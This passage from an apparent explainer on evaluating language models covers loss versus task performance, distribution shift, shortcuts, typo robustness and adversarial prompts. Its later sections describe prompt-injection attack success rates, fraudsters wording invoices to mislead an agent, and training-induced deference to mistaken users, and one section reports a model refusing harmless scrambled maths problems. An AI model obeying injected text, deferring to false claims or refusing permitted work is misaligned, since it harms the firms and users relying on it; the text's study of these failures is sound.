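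A model can also have good coverage despite a large KL divergence. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is in a currency that never appeared in a model's training data, and the model gives that currency a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is infinite, but it fails to cover only one invoice in 10,000. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues lengthened the paths from 8 to 16 and then 24 intermediate layers and included a small share of graphs too hard to learn. KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage hardly changed.

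They argue that this is typical, and prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even when its KL divergence is very large. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data's distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit to the sample. They also find a case in which coverage deteriorates with length under plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of the usual training algorithm, and show that rescaling the gradients prevents this. A high loss on long responses and a low average loss per token are therefore both weak evidence of how well a model will perform a task.

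### Loss and task scores in trained models

Loss can also be a poor guide to task performance in ordinary language models, outside controlled experiments with graphs and bit strings. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), a simple transformation of the loss predicted the task score along a straight line. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

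The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than C4 models did when the loss was measured on web pages, but the order reversed when it was measured on program code. A developer could therefore conclude that either collection gives better CoQA scores at a given loss, depending on the text used to measure it.

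Better text prediction can still go with better performance on tasks outside the 39%. If ability on a task appears suddenly, the task fails the test for a straight line, even though the models that predict text best also do best on it. The evidence also comes from only two research projects, one of which used models with no more than a billion parameters.

Some of the irregularity in task scores is noise. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run in most of the nine task categories but fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, and the models' answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Over the last fifth of training, the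 13-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Larger models' scores were not consistently steadier. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations and usually raised the scores slightly.

Other studies have found reversals with an identifiable cause. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. They trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on worked examples) for 12 tasks in reasoning, language understanding and safety.

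In three of the five groups of models that Han and colleagues trained, some model with a lower loss did worse after fine-tuning than one with a higher loss. The clearest example was an OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter. Its loss on held-out text was 2.6088 nats with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, both of the models with higher loss did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the one with the lowest loss, and the model trained with 0.3 did best.

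Their explanation is that strong weight decay leaves a model easier to adapt. Models trained this way overfitted their training data less, and simple classifiers could read a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the models' internal activity. But each group had at most ten models, and lower loss still tended to go with better results. The researchers also note that a much lower loss may matter more than ease of adaptation for very large models trained for a very long time.

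Longer training can have a similar effect. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint performed better before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned on the same conversations to follow instructions, the later one scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

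A drop that small could be mistaken for the fluctuations that Nishida and colleagues measured, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence. Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added fixed-size random noise to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Past a certain point, this increase outweighed the benefit of further training, and the model was worse after the noise than one trained for less time. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so either it starts later in larger models or it doesn't affect them in the same way.

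### Large differences in loss

All of these reversals involve small differences in loss, from about a hundredth to a tenth of a nat in the weight-decay study. Larger differences in loss predict task performance much more reliably. As Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, several studies have found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tend to score about the same on tasks when they reach the same loss. Part of the apparent irregularity comes from comparing models over too narrow a range of losses. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one of the two projects that Lourie and colleagues examined, but did in the other, where the models' losses varied more.

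*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the regularity "perplexity-capability correspondence". The paper relies on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture, training settings and how text is split into tokens, as long as the training data stay the same. The reversal between C4 and RedPajama is consistent with that condition. The weight-decay results are harder to reconcile with the study's finding, since only a training setting changed, though they concern performance after fine-tuning.

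Dilution helps explain why both findings can be true. When a developer greatly increases a model's size and training data, the model usually gets better at predicting nearly every kind of token, including those that determine whether it succeeds at a task. But a difference of 0.015 nats between two similar models may come entirely from how well they predict style. Loss is therefore a good guide to whether a much larger training run will produce a more capable model, but a poor way to choose between two models with almost equal losses.

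### What reinforcement learning can repair

Reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a whole response, so averaging can't hide a decisive error. The model in the opening example names the right supplier once in 100 attempts. That error adds only 0.005 nats to the average loss but accounts for nearly all of the missing reward. If training gives the model 64 attempts at the same note, there is a 47% chance that at least one is right, and the algorithm can then make that response more probable.

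This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If the right name had come up once in a million attempts, the chance of a success in 64 attempts would have been about 0.006%. Many current algorithms compare attempts at the same problem, and if every attempt fails, there is no success to make more probable. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues as evidence that a model's best-of-N results before reinforcement learning strongly indicate how well it will do afterwards. They also cite a finding that the best checkpoint for starting reinforcement learning sometimes comes from the middle of fine-tuning on worked examples. This would be expected if fine-tuning can lower the loss while reducing coverage, as it did in the graph experiment.

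Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more likely to appear. The title of Wu and colleagues' paper, *The Invisible Leash*, reflects the sceptical view. One way to test it is to compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Imagine ten problems, each of which the original model solves on 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves six of them 95% of the time and the other four never. Training would have made the model far more useful, raising its success rate on a single attempt from 5% to 57%. But within 256 attempts the original model would almost certainly solve all ten problems, while the trained model would still solve only six.

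Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, also rewards guessing when k is large. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would almost always produce the right answer within 64 tries. If the test scores only the final answer, a high pass@k for the original model may reflect lucky answers with faulty reasoning, and training that removes those answers doesn't reduce the model's ability.

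The argument for new abilities is that training can make a model reliable enough at steps it could already sometimes do to solve whole problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem requires five steps, and the original model gets each one right a tenth of the time, independently of the others. It would solve the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely for training on that problem alone to make progress. Training on easier problems that reward each step separately could raise the success rate per step to 90%, and the model would then solve the full problem 59% of the time.

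Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to do a task. An ordinary language model gives every possible string some probability above zero, so reinforcement learning literally always makes an existing response more likely. That claim is useful in practice only if we specify how many attempts the model gets, which is N in the coverage profile. The five-step solution counts as a new ability if N is 100 but not if N is 1,000,000.

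The factual question in the dispute is how far training can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, and there is no theoretical answer yet. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary for best-of-N, but say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear. They also note that their measure may be too strict for reasoning tasks, where a model can reach the right answer by a route that isn't in the training data.

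## Inputs that differ from the training data

Prediction loss and coverage describe how well a model does on text like its training data. Along with a good record on last year's invoices, they are poor guides to how the model will handle next month's invoices if those differ from the training data.

### How inputs can change

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in how often each input x occurs, written p(x), while the right response y to each input, written p(y|x), stays the same. The Brazilian invoices are an example, since "1.250,00" is new to the agent but the firm still pays what it owes.

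Concept shift is the statistical term for a change in p(y|x), the rule that links inputs to correct outputs. Suppose the firm lowers its tolerance for mismatches from 2% to 0.5%. An invoice that is 1% above its purchase order looks exactly as it did last year, but the agent should now send it to a person. Even an agent with a perfect record will get this wrong unless someone tells it the new tolerance.

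Accuracy can also fall when the mix of cases changes, even if every case is of a familiar kind. Suppose an agent handles 99% of ordinary invoices and 60% of credit notes correctly. When credit notes make up 1% of the documents, its overall accuracy is 98.6%. If a product recall raises their share to 20%, accuracy falls to 91.2%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of document. The firm could have calculated this drop in advance from separate scores for invoices and credit notes, but it could not have used last year's documents to measure how the agent reads a number format they didn't contain, such as "1.250,00".

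### Rare inputs barely affect the loss

The same weighting explains why a low prediction loss guarantees so little about unusual inputs. If one kind of input makes up a share w of the training text, and the model's loss on it exceeds the entropy by d nats per token, that kind adds w × d to the average excess D. The excess cannot be negative for any kind of input, so the only limit on d is:

d ≤ D / w

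If a kind of input makes up one in 10,000 tokens of the training text, a model with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, far below Chinchilla's estimated 0.25, could still have an excess of up to 100 nats per token on that kind of input. At that limit, the model would give a next token that was almost certain to occur a probability of about 4 × 10^−44.

A much smaller error is enough to ruin the work. An excess of 5 nats per token is about the size of the misnamed-supplier error described earlier, and it would also barely change the average. But if a fifth of the documents a firm gives the model are of this kind, the average excess across all the firm's documents is at least 1 nat per token.

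The limit describes the worst case. Models don't learn each kind of text separately, so training on American invoices usually helps with Brazilian ones. How much of the learning carries over has to be tested, because the average loss on the original distribution doesn't measure it. Coverage doesn't measure it either, since it is a share of the responses in the training data.

### Shortcuts

A model may fail on new inputs because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer on the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Suppose the firm's old scanner stamped "copy" on every duplicate invoice in its records. An agent that looks for the stamp flags the same documents as one that compares invoice numbers, amounts and dates, so the two have the same loss, and the stamp may well be easier to learn. When the firm replaces the scanner, the agent that relies on the stamp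 stops finding duplicates.

Only inputs for which the shortcut and the rule give different answers can distinguish the two agents, and the training data may contain none. Researchers therefore make such inputs by changing something the rule ignores. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models how many identical items a string contained, and measured the length up to which each model gave the exact count more than half the time. A general counting procedure would work for any symbol. But one frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, and only up to 19 when section signs did. Its procedure must depend partly on how the string looks, although the result doesn't show which pattern it relies on.

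Comparisons between models can still be useful despite this dependence. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator. The choice of model explained 77% of the variance (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the combination explained 6%. The models ranked in mostly the same order whichever symbols they had to count.

### The pull of probable answers

A second mechanism comes directly from next-token prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, argued that a model trained to predict text will favour answers that are probable as text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

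P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer accounts for the input. The second is how common that answer is as text, regardless of the input. The main example is the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Only one message can produce a given ciphertext, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and the second should therefore make no difference. But a trained model's estimates are never that exact, so wrong messages keep some probability, and more common messages keep more of it.

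In one decoding test, GPT-4 wrote that some people's names were "changed for security reasons" when the correct word was "chanted". To see how this could happen, suppose the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 19 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times more common in such a sentence. The odds are then 100 to 19 for "changed", so the model gives "chanted" a probability of only 16%. If its reading of the letters favoured "chanted" by 9,999 to 1, that probability would be 99%.

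The pull is therefore stronger when the right answer is less probable and the model's reading of the input is noisier. Noise should be worst on tasks that are rare in the training data, so models are especially likely to fail when an unfamiliar task has an improbable right answer.

### Ciphers, counting and linear functions

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 simple tasks with five models of the time, including GPT-4. The scores are now history, but the design is still useful because each comparison keeps the difficulty of the rule constant. For most of the tasks that used sentences, the probable answers came from news articles. The researchers made improbable ones by substituting unlikely words and then shuffling them, which produced strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the two:

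| Task | Probable answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Models showed a similar pattern when they counted the words in lists of up to 100 words. They were often most accurate when the answer was a multiple of ten, and these are the numbers people write most. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the right number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

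Other comparisons changed the rule slightly, for example by shifting each letter 12 places in the alphabet (rot-12) instead of 13 (rot-13). Rot-12 is no harder to decode, but rot-13 is more than 100 times as common on the web because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on each of the other 22. By the formula for rare inputs, 1 nat of excess loss on rot-13 text would raise the average loss as much as 100 nats of excess loss on text 100 times rarer.

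GPT-4's mistakes on the rare shifts also fit the Bayesian account. When asked to decode a rot-10 message about a university professor, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If a model can extract almost nothing from the input, its answer depends only on how common the possible texts are. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses this to measure a model's baseline preferences, by asking the model to infer the shift from ciphertexts that give no evidence for any particular one.

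For linear functions, the common case was (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare case was (7/5)x + 31. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well on the common case and poorly on the rare one. The gap may be due to memorisation as well as rarity, since web pages often give a temperature in both units and a model could have memorised the pairs instead of calculating the answer.

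Unusual inputs lowered accuracy much less than unusual answers or rules did. The clear exception was giving a public figure's birthday, where accuracy was much lower for less common names. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have seen that person's date in training. When a rule connected the input to the answer, the models could often apply it to inputs that weren't in their training data.

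The models had to answer immediately, without working through the steps. Prompting GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores on ciphers considerably, but both effects remained. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. People also find familiar tasks and probable sentences easier, so without a test of people under the same conditions, the results can't show that the effects are unique to models.

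### Reasoning models on unfamiliar tasks

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The same group repeated part of its study with this model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). On ciphers, o1-preview did far better than GPT-4 on both the most and least probable messages, but its accuracy still fell from 92% on the most probable to 47% on the least probable.

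For o1-preview, the gap between common and rare rules almost disappeared. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. Scores this high leave little room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was again much better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the messages were less probable, it again did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13. It also wrote far more tokens for the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks, a difference that the original accuracy scores did not show.

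*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) tested GPT-5 on short programs written in a standard notation and in an alternative notation that programmers would not expect. GPT-5 was less accurate on the alternative notation even though it used more tokens, and raising its output limit did not solve the problem.

In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested models on unfamiliar rules by generating artificial languages at random from machines with three internal states and three symbols. In one task, the model saw 30 symbols, 29 of them labelled 0 or 1 according to a hidden rule, and had to label the last. GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time. A 6-gram model, which only finds an earlier occurrence of the preceding five characters and copies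 what followed, scored 93.5%.

GPT-5's score rose to 96.7% when the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the labels and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A search through every possible machine scored about the same. On a second task, completing strings so that they belonged to the language, the equivalent prompt lowered GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 66.0%. A word problem about rooms with coloured walls raised it to 87.5%, still below the 6-gram model's 91.7%. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages, so each of these figures is uncertain by several points. Still, on the labelling task, telling the model what kind of rule to look for removed nearly all of its errors.

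Extra reasoning has done less for counting. Across 205 models, Dai and Fan found that exact counting broke down at a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627, in the measurements where they could locate a limit. For 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change from turning it on was zero, although it used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes don't help because identical items give the model no landmark for attaching a running total.

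Many of the wrong counts were round numbers, as were many of GPT-4's. A bias toward probable answers could explain these, but not all the errors. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, which looks more like losing track of a hundred while counting than preferring a common number.

### Contamination and rewritten tests

When test questions and their answers appear in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the test measures performance on familiar inputs. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It will score 72%, because it gets all the memorised problems right and 60% of the rest. On similar new problems, it will score only 60%. A lower prediction loss doesn't reveal contamination, because memorising the test also lowers the loss on that text.

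One way to detect contamination is to rewrite the questions. Changing the numbers in a word problem makes a memorised answer wrong, so a large fall in the score suggests memorisation, though the fall is hard to interpret if the new numbers also make the arithmetic harder. Another method is to use a counterfactual version, which keeps the material but changes the rule. In a study that McCoy and colleagues discuss, Wu and colleagues asked models what a Python program would do if the language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. Models of that period did worse than under Python's real rule. A programmer might also make mistakes, but would know what to adjust.

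Results of this kind go out of date quickly, so claims about current models need tests of those models. GPT-4 failed almost completely on rot-12, but a year later o1-preview showed little or no visible gap except on the harder messages.

### Competition problems in disguise

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes how mathematics problems are presented without changing the mathematics. It applies 13 fixed transformations to the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some insert "not not" before words or redefine words as their opposites. Others mix two problems together line by line, word by word or character by character. Several reverse the order of sentences, words or letters, and the rest lay the text out in a grid, for example as a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

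A short program can undo each transformation exactly, and a person could do so with pen and paper. The prompt included the rule for each transformation and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it, except for "not not", which needs no decoding. This separates failure to recognise that a problem has been transformed from failure to undo the transformation and then do the mathematics.

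Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 13 changes. The five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less robust. Their average drops included 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% or 54% (the paper gives both figures) for Nemotron-7B, the worst. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got nothing right on some tasks that broke words into separate characters.

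Claude Opus 4.6's performance fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to evade them. A refusal leaves the problem unsolved, but it is easier to notice than a wrong answer, and it doesn't show whether the model could have done the mathematics.

The test limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong, which may explain part of the open-weight models' loss of accuracy. Nemotron-7B averaged about 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and solved none of the problems, so many of its attempts were probably cut short. This explanation fits Qwen3-30B less well. When text ran up and down the columns of a grid, it was right about 1% of the time but averaged only 13,000 tokens.

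The models compared also differ in several ways at once. All five open-weight models date from 2025 and have at most 120 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the large open-weight models of late 2026. Even the strongest models performed unevenly. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid but 65% when it snaked down the columns. The rule is equally simple in both cases, but only the row arrangement keeps whole words together in the order the model reads them.

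High scores on this test don't rule out contamination either. The transformations preserve the answers, so a model that decodes enough of a problem to recognise it could recall the solution. GPT-5.4's result does show that it could reliably decode transformed problems that the weaker models couldn't.

### Typing errors

Far more ordinary changes can do more damage to the same model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put typing errors in a tenth of the words in a question, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" and left the original words intact.

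Qwen3.5-9B normally solved 84.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Typos that hit a neighbouring key lowered this to 70.6%, and swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%. Adding filler made the prompts longer but left accuracy at 84.0%, so length did not explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the way misspelt words split into unusual tokens, which give the model the wrong content and draw its attention away from other words.

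Another test supports the idea that unfamiliarity matters more than fragmentation. Errors typical of scanned text broke words into even more pieces than swapped letters did, but Llama-3.3-70B still solved 91% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 79% with swapped letters and 95% with clean text. The researchers attribute this to the scanning errors producing familiar fragments. Each score is based on 100 problems.

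The study also tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and with it set to high. The table gives the number of percentage points it lost to neighbouring-key errors:

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 11 | 19 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 16 | 8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 6 | 23 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic in words) | 4 | 9 |
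| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 |

Neither reasoning nor two years of progress seems to have protected GPT-5.4 from swapped letters. Swapping letters lowered its GSM8K score by 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it, compared with 18 for GPT-4o, from 2024. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the loss larger, but the evidence for that is weaker than the averages make it seem. GPT-5.4 answered only 100 questions per test, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Without reasoning, its HellaSwag score even rose by 3 points when letters were swapped, and on PIQA, reasoning halved the loss.

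Some of this loss comes from typing errors that change the question, rather than from brittleness. If swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly solves the problem as written will be marked wrong. In four smaller models, swapping characters made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when the swap affected a number and 33% when it didn't. A wrong number would mislead a person too. The 33% is better evidence of brittleness, since a careful reader could usually work out what a misspelt word was meant to be.

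Correcting the text first did not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost on BoolQ to neighbouring-key errors, but it made the results worse when letters were swapped, because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with the wrong word. When the model rewrote the questions, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13%, because it also altered the passages that contained the answers.

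### General robustness or familiar changes

One interpretation of these results is that models become more robust with scale and reasoning. GPT-4 failed on most shift ciphers, while o1-preview decoded them well. GPT-5.4's score barely fell on disguised problems that reduced smaller models' scores to zero. Swapping letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 28 points, but lowered the score of a later 70-billion-parameter model in the same family by only 13.

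A more sceptical interpretation is that models have learnt the particular changes that researchers publish. The first version of the cipher study appeared in 2023, a year before o1-preview, and anyone can write a program to generate unlimited rot-12 training examples. Zigzag ciphers and text that runs in alternating directions are also old and have their own reference articles. None of the studies shows that a developer trained on such examples, and OpenAI published few details of how it made o1, but a good score on a known change could reflect either a general skill or practice on that change.

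Rules generated at random are better evidence, because developers could not have trained a model specifically on most of them. Without help, GPT-5 did not match a 6-gram model on the artificial languages, which it should have done if it had a fully general ability to adapt. But a sentence about three-state machines brought it to the level of an exhaustive search, which should not have happened if it had only learnt published changes.

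Performance seems to depend more on whether the prompt states the rule. GPT-5.4 handled bizarre transformations when the prompt described them and every character was recoverable. It did much worse with ordinary misspellings, for which it had no rule and sometimes no way to recover the original. GPT-5 improved on the labelling task once it was told what sort of rule to look for. Counting identical items is an exception, since the rule is clear but reasoning still didn't help most models. The studies also used different questions, so comparing them provides weak evidence at most.

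The firm with new suppliers in Brazil should therefore tell the agent that a comma marks the decimals, because current models handle a stated rule much better than an unannounced change. This works only for changes that the firm has noticed, and no instruction can restore an amount that the supplier mistyped.

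## Misleading and adversarial prompts

One sentence about commas is enough to deal with the number format of the firm's Brazilian suppliers, because they don't choose it to confuse anyone. A fraudster, however, chooses the wording on an invoice for its effect on the agent, and can try another if the first fails. A low failure rate on ordinary invoices therefore offers limited protection, because the fraudster needs only one wording that works.

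### Average and worst-case performance

Let s(x) be the probability that a model does its task correctly on input x. An ordinary test estimates the average over the inputs that happen to come up. An opponent looks for the lowest value within reach:

average performance = Σ p(x) s(x)

worst-case performance = min s(x), over every x in A

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and A is the set of inputs the opponent could use. Suppose an invoice could carry any of a million equally likely cover notes, and 100 of them always make the agent pay the wrong account. The agent's average performance is 99.99%, but its worst-case performance is zero because the opponent can choose one of those 100 notes.

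Ordinary distribution shift replaces p(x) with other frequencies, which the firm can measure, but an opponent can put all the probability on a single input. The limit on excess loss for rare inputs, d ≤ D/w, is then too large to be useful, because the opponent can pick inputs so rare in the training text that w is almost zero.

Few opponents know in advance which input will work, so they make repeated attempts. If the model fails each one independently with probability f, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

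P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, it could fail only about once in 10,000.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks on that model, released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded on 9.4% of attempts in half the scenarios and never in the rest, the average would also be 4.7%, but even unlimited attempts would succeed in only half the scenarios. An opponent who learns from each failure, however, succeeds sooner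 than independent attempts would.

A well-meaning manager who misremembers a total isn't searching for the agent's weak point, so the right measure of the harm from such mistakes is the average harm across managers' real messages.

### How context misleads a text predictor

To predict many kinds of text well, a model has to infer from the context which kind it is continuing. An ideal predictor would average over the possibilities:

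q(y | c) = Σ P(k | c) q(y | k, c)

In this formula, c is the context, y is a continuation, and k is a kind of document, such as a ledger, a forum thread or an exam with model answers. Real models don't have to calculate this sum explicitly, but it shows how a few extra words can change the output without changing the task, because they change P(k | c).

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 36, and the model's own working favours 36 over 42 by 9 to 1, but the prompt includes a claim that the answer is 42. If such a claim is 19 times as common in the training text when 42 is right as when 36 is right, the odds become 19 to 9 in favour of 42, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 68%. The effect shrinks when the model's working is more reliable, as does the pull of probable answers. If the working favoured 36 by 999 to 1, the same claim would raise the probability of 42 to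 only 2%.

False premises can mislead a model in a similar way. People mostly ask why something happened when it did happen, so an explanation usually follows a "why" question. In ordinary documents, a request for one more calculation is also often followed by that calculation, no matter who wrote the request. Predicting these continuations lowers the training loss on ordinary text, but the predictions fail when the writer of the context was mistaken or wanted to mislead.

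### What post-training corrects and what it adds

Post-training can reward the right answer whether or not the prompt contains a wrong hint, and can include examples in which the model points out a false premise. Developers also train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat text in a document or web page as information, not as instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated opponent that generates malicious instructions, to make the model resist them while still completing the legitimate task.

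Training on people's preferences can also add a weakness, which is deference to the user. Suppose the people who compare answers can't check a technical point, and choose the answer that agrees with the user two times out of three. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, turns this into a difference in reward of ln 2, or 0.69. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the ideal result is:

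q_new(y) ∝ q_old(y) exp[r(y)/β]

Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model agreed with a mistaken user 10% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds of agreement quadruple and the rate rises to 31%. With β at 0.1, the odds increase about a thousandfold and the rate reaches 99%. These numbers only illustrate how a mild preference can grow, because real training may not reach this ideal and can also reward answers that software can check. The effect should be largest on questions where the raters can't tell who is right.

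An agent should accept much of what its user says, so developers can't simply train it not to defer. A finance manager has the authority to lower the tolerance to 0.5% or pay an invoice late, but a wrong total is still wrong if the manager insists it is right. The model has to separate decisions that belong to the user from claims that may be false, and a single message often contains both.

### A graded test of seven changes

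Most robustness tests make one kind of change at one level of severity. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity, to the same 100 school arithmetic problems. Six kinds leave the answer unchanged: rewording, typing errors and other noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding with unneeded material on the same topic, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to say so.

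A language model wrote 5,673 variants, and automatic checks of their numbers and meaning accepted 4,473 of them. For five of the families, the level depended on how much of the text had changed in the finished variant, so a variant meant for level 3 counted as level 2 if it came out milder. The levels for conflicting instructions depended on how forceful the instructions were, and the levels for unanswerable problems were five different reasons why no answer existed.

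Golsefid summarised the results with three metrics. Accuracy is the average score for correctness. Stability gives more weight to variants whose text changed more:

stability = Σ (correctness × change) / Σ change

The change is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that match between the original and the variant, and T is the combined length of the two. If a model solves a variant with a change of 0.1 and fails one with a change of 0.4, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1/0.5, or 0.20. The collapse point is the lowest level at which the model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

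The four models were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. The table gives their stability, with the collapse point in brackets where there was one. The top row shows plain accuracy on the original problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
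| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (1) | 0.73 |
| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (5) | 0.74 (5) | 0.69 (2) | 0.56 (4) |
| Unanswerable problems | 0.70 (3) | 0.66 (3) | 0.71 (3) | 0.77 (5) |

All four models handled rewording and new formatting, and the two strongest also handled noise, irrelevant sentences and padding. The performance of all four fell sharply under conflicting instructions and on unanswerable problems. A single average would have hidden this pattern, as well as how differently Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini behave, since their scores on the original problems are only five points apart.

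The strong models resisted noise, yet Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors hurt performance. The results may differ partly because Golsefid's checks rejected variants whose numbers had changed, and errors in numbers were the most harmful in Zhu and colleagues' tests of smaller models.

Average accuracy across all seven families fell sharply at level 5, to 0.65 for o4-mini and between 0.41 and 0.46 for the others. Golsefid placed the problems with impossible premises at this level, and nearly all of the o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o mini responses to them were wrong, so the drop doesn't show that models tolerate moderate changes and then break under strong ones.

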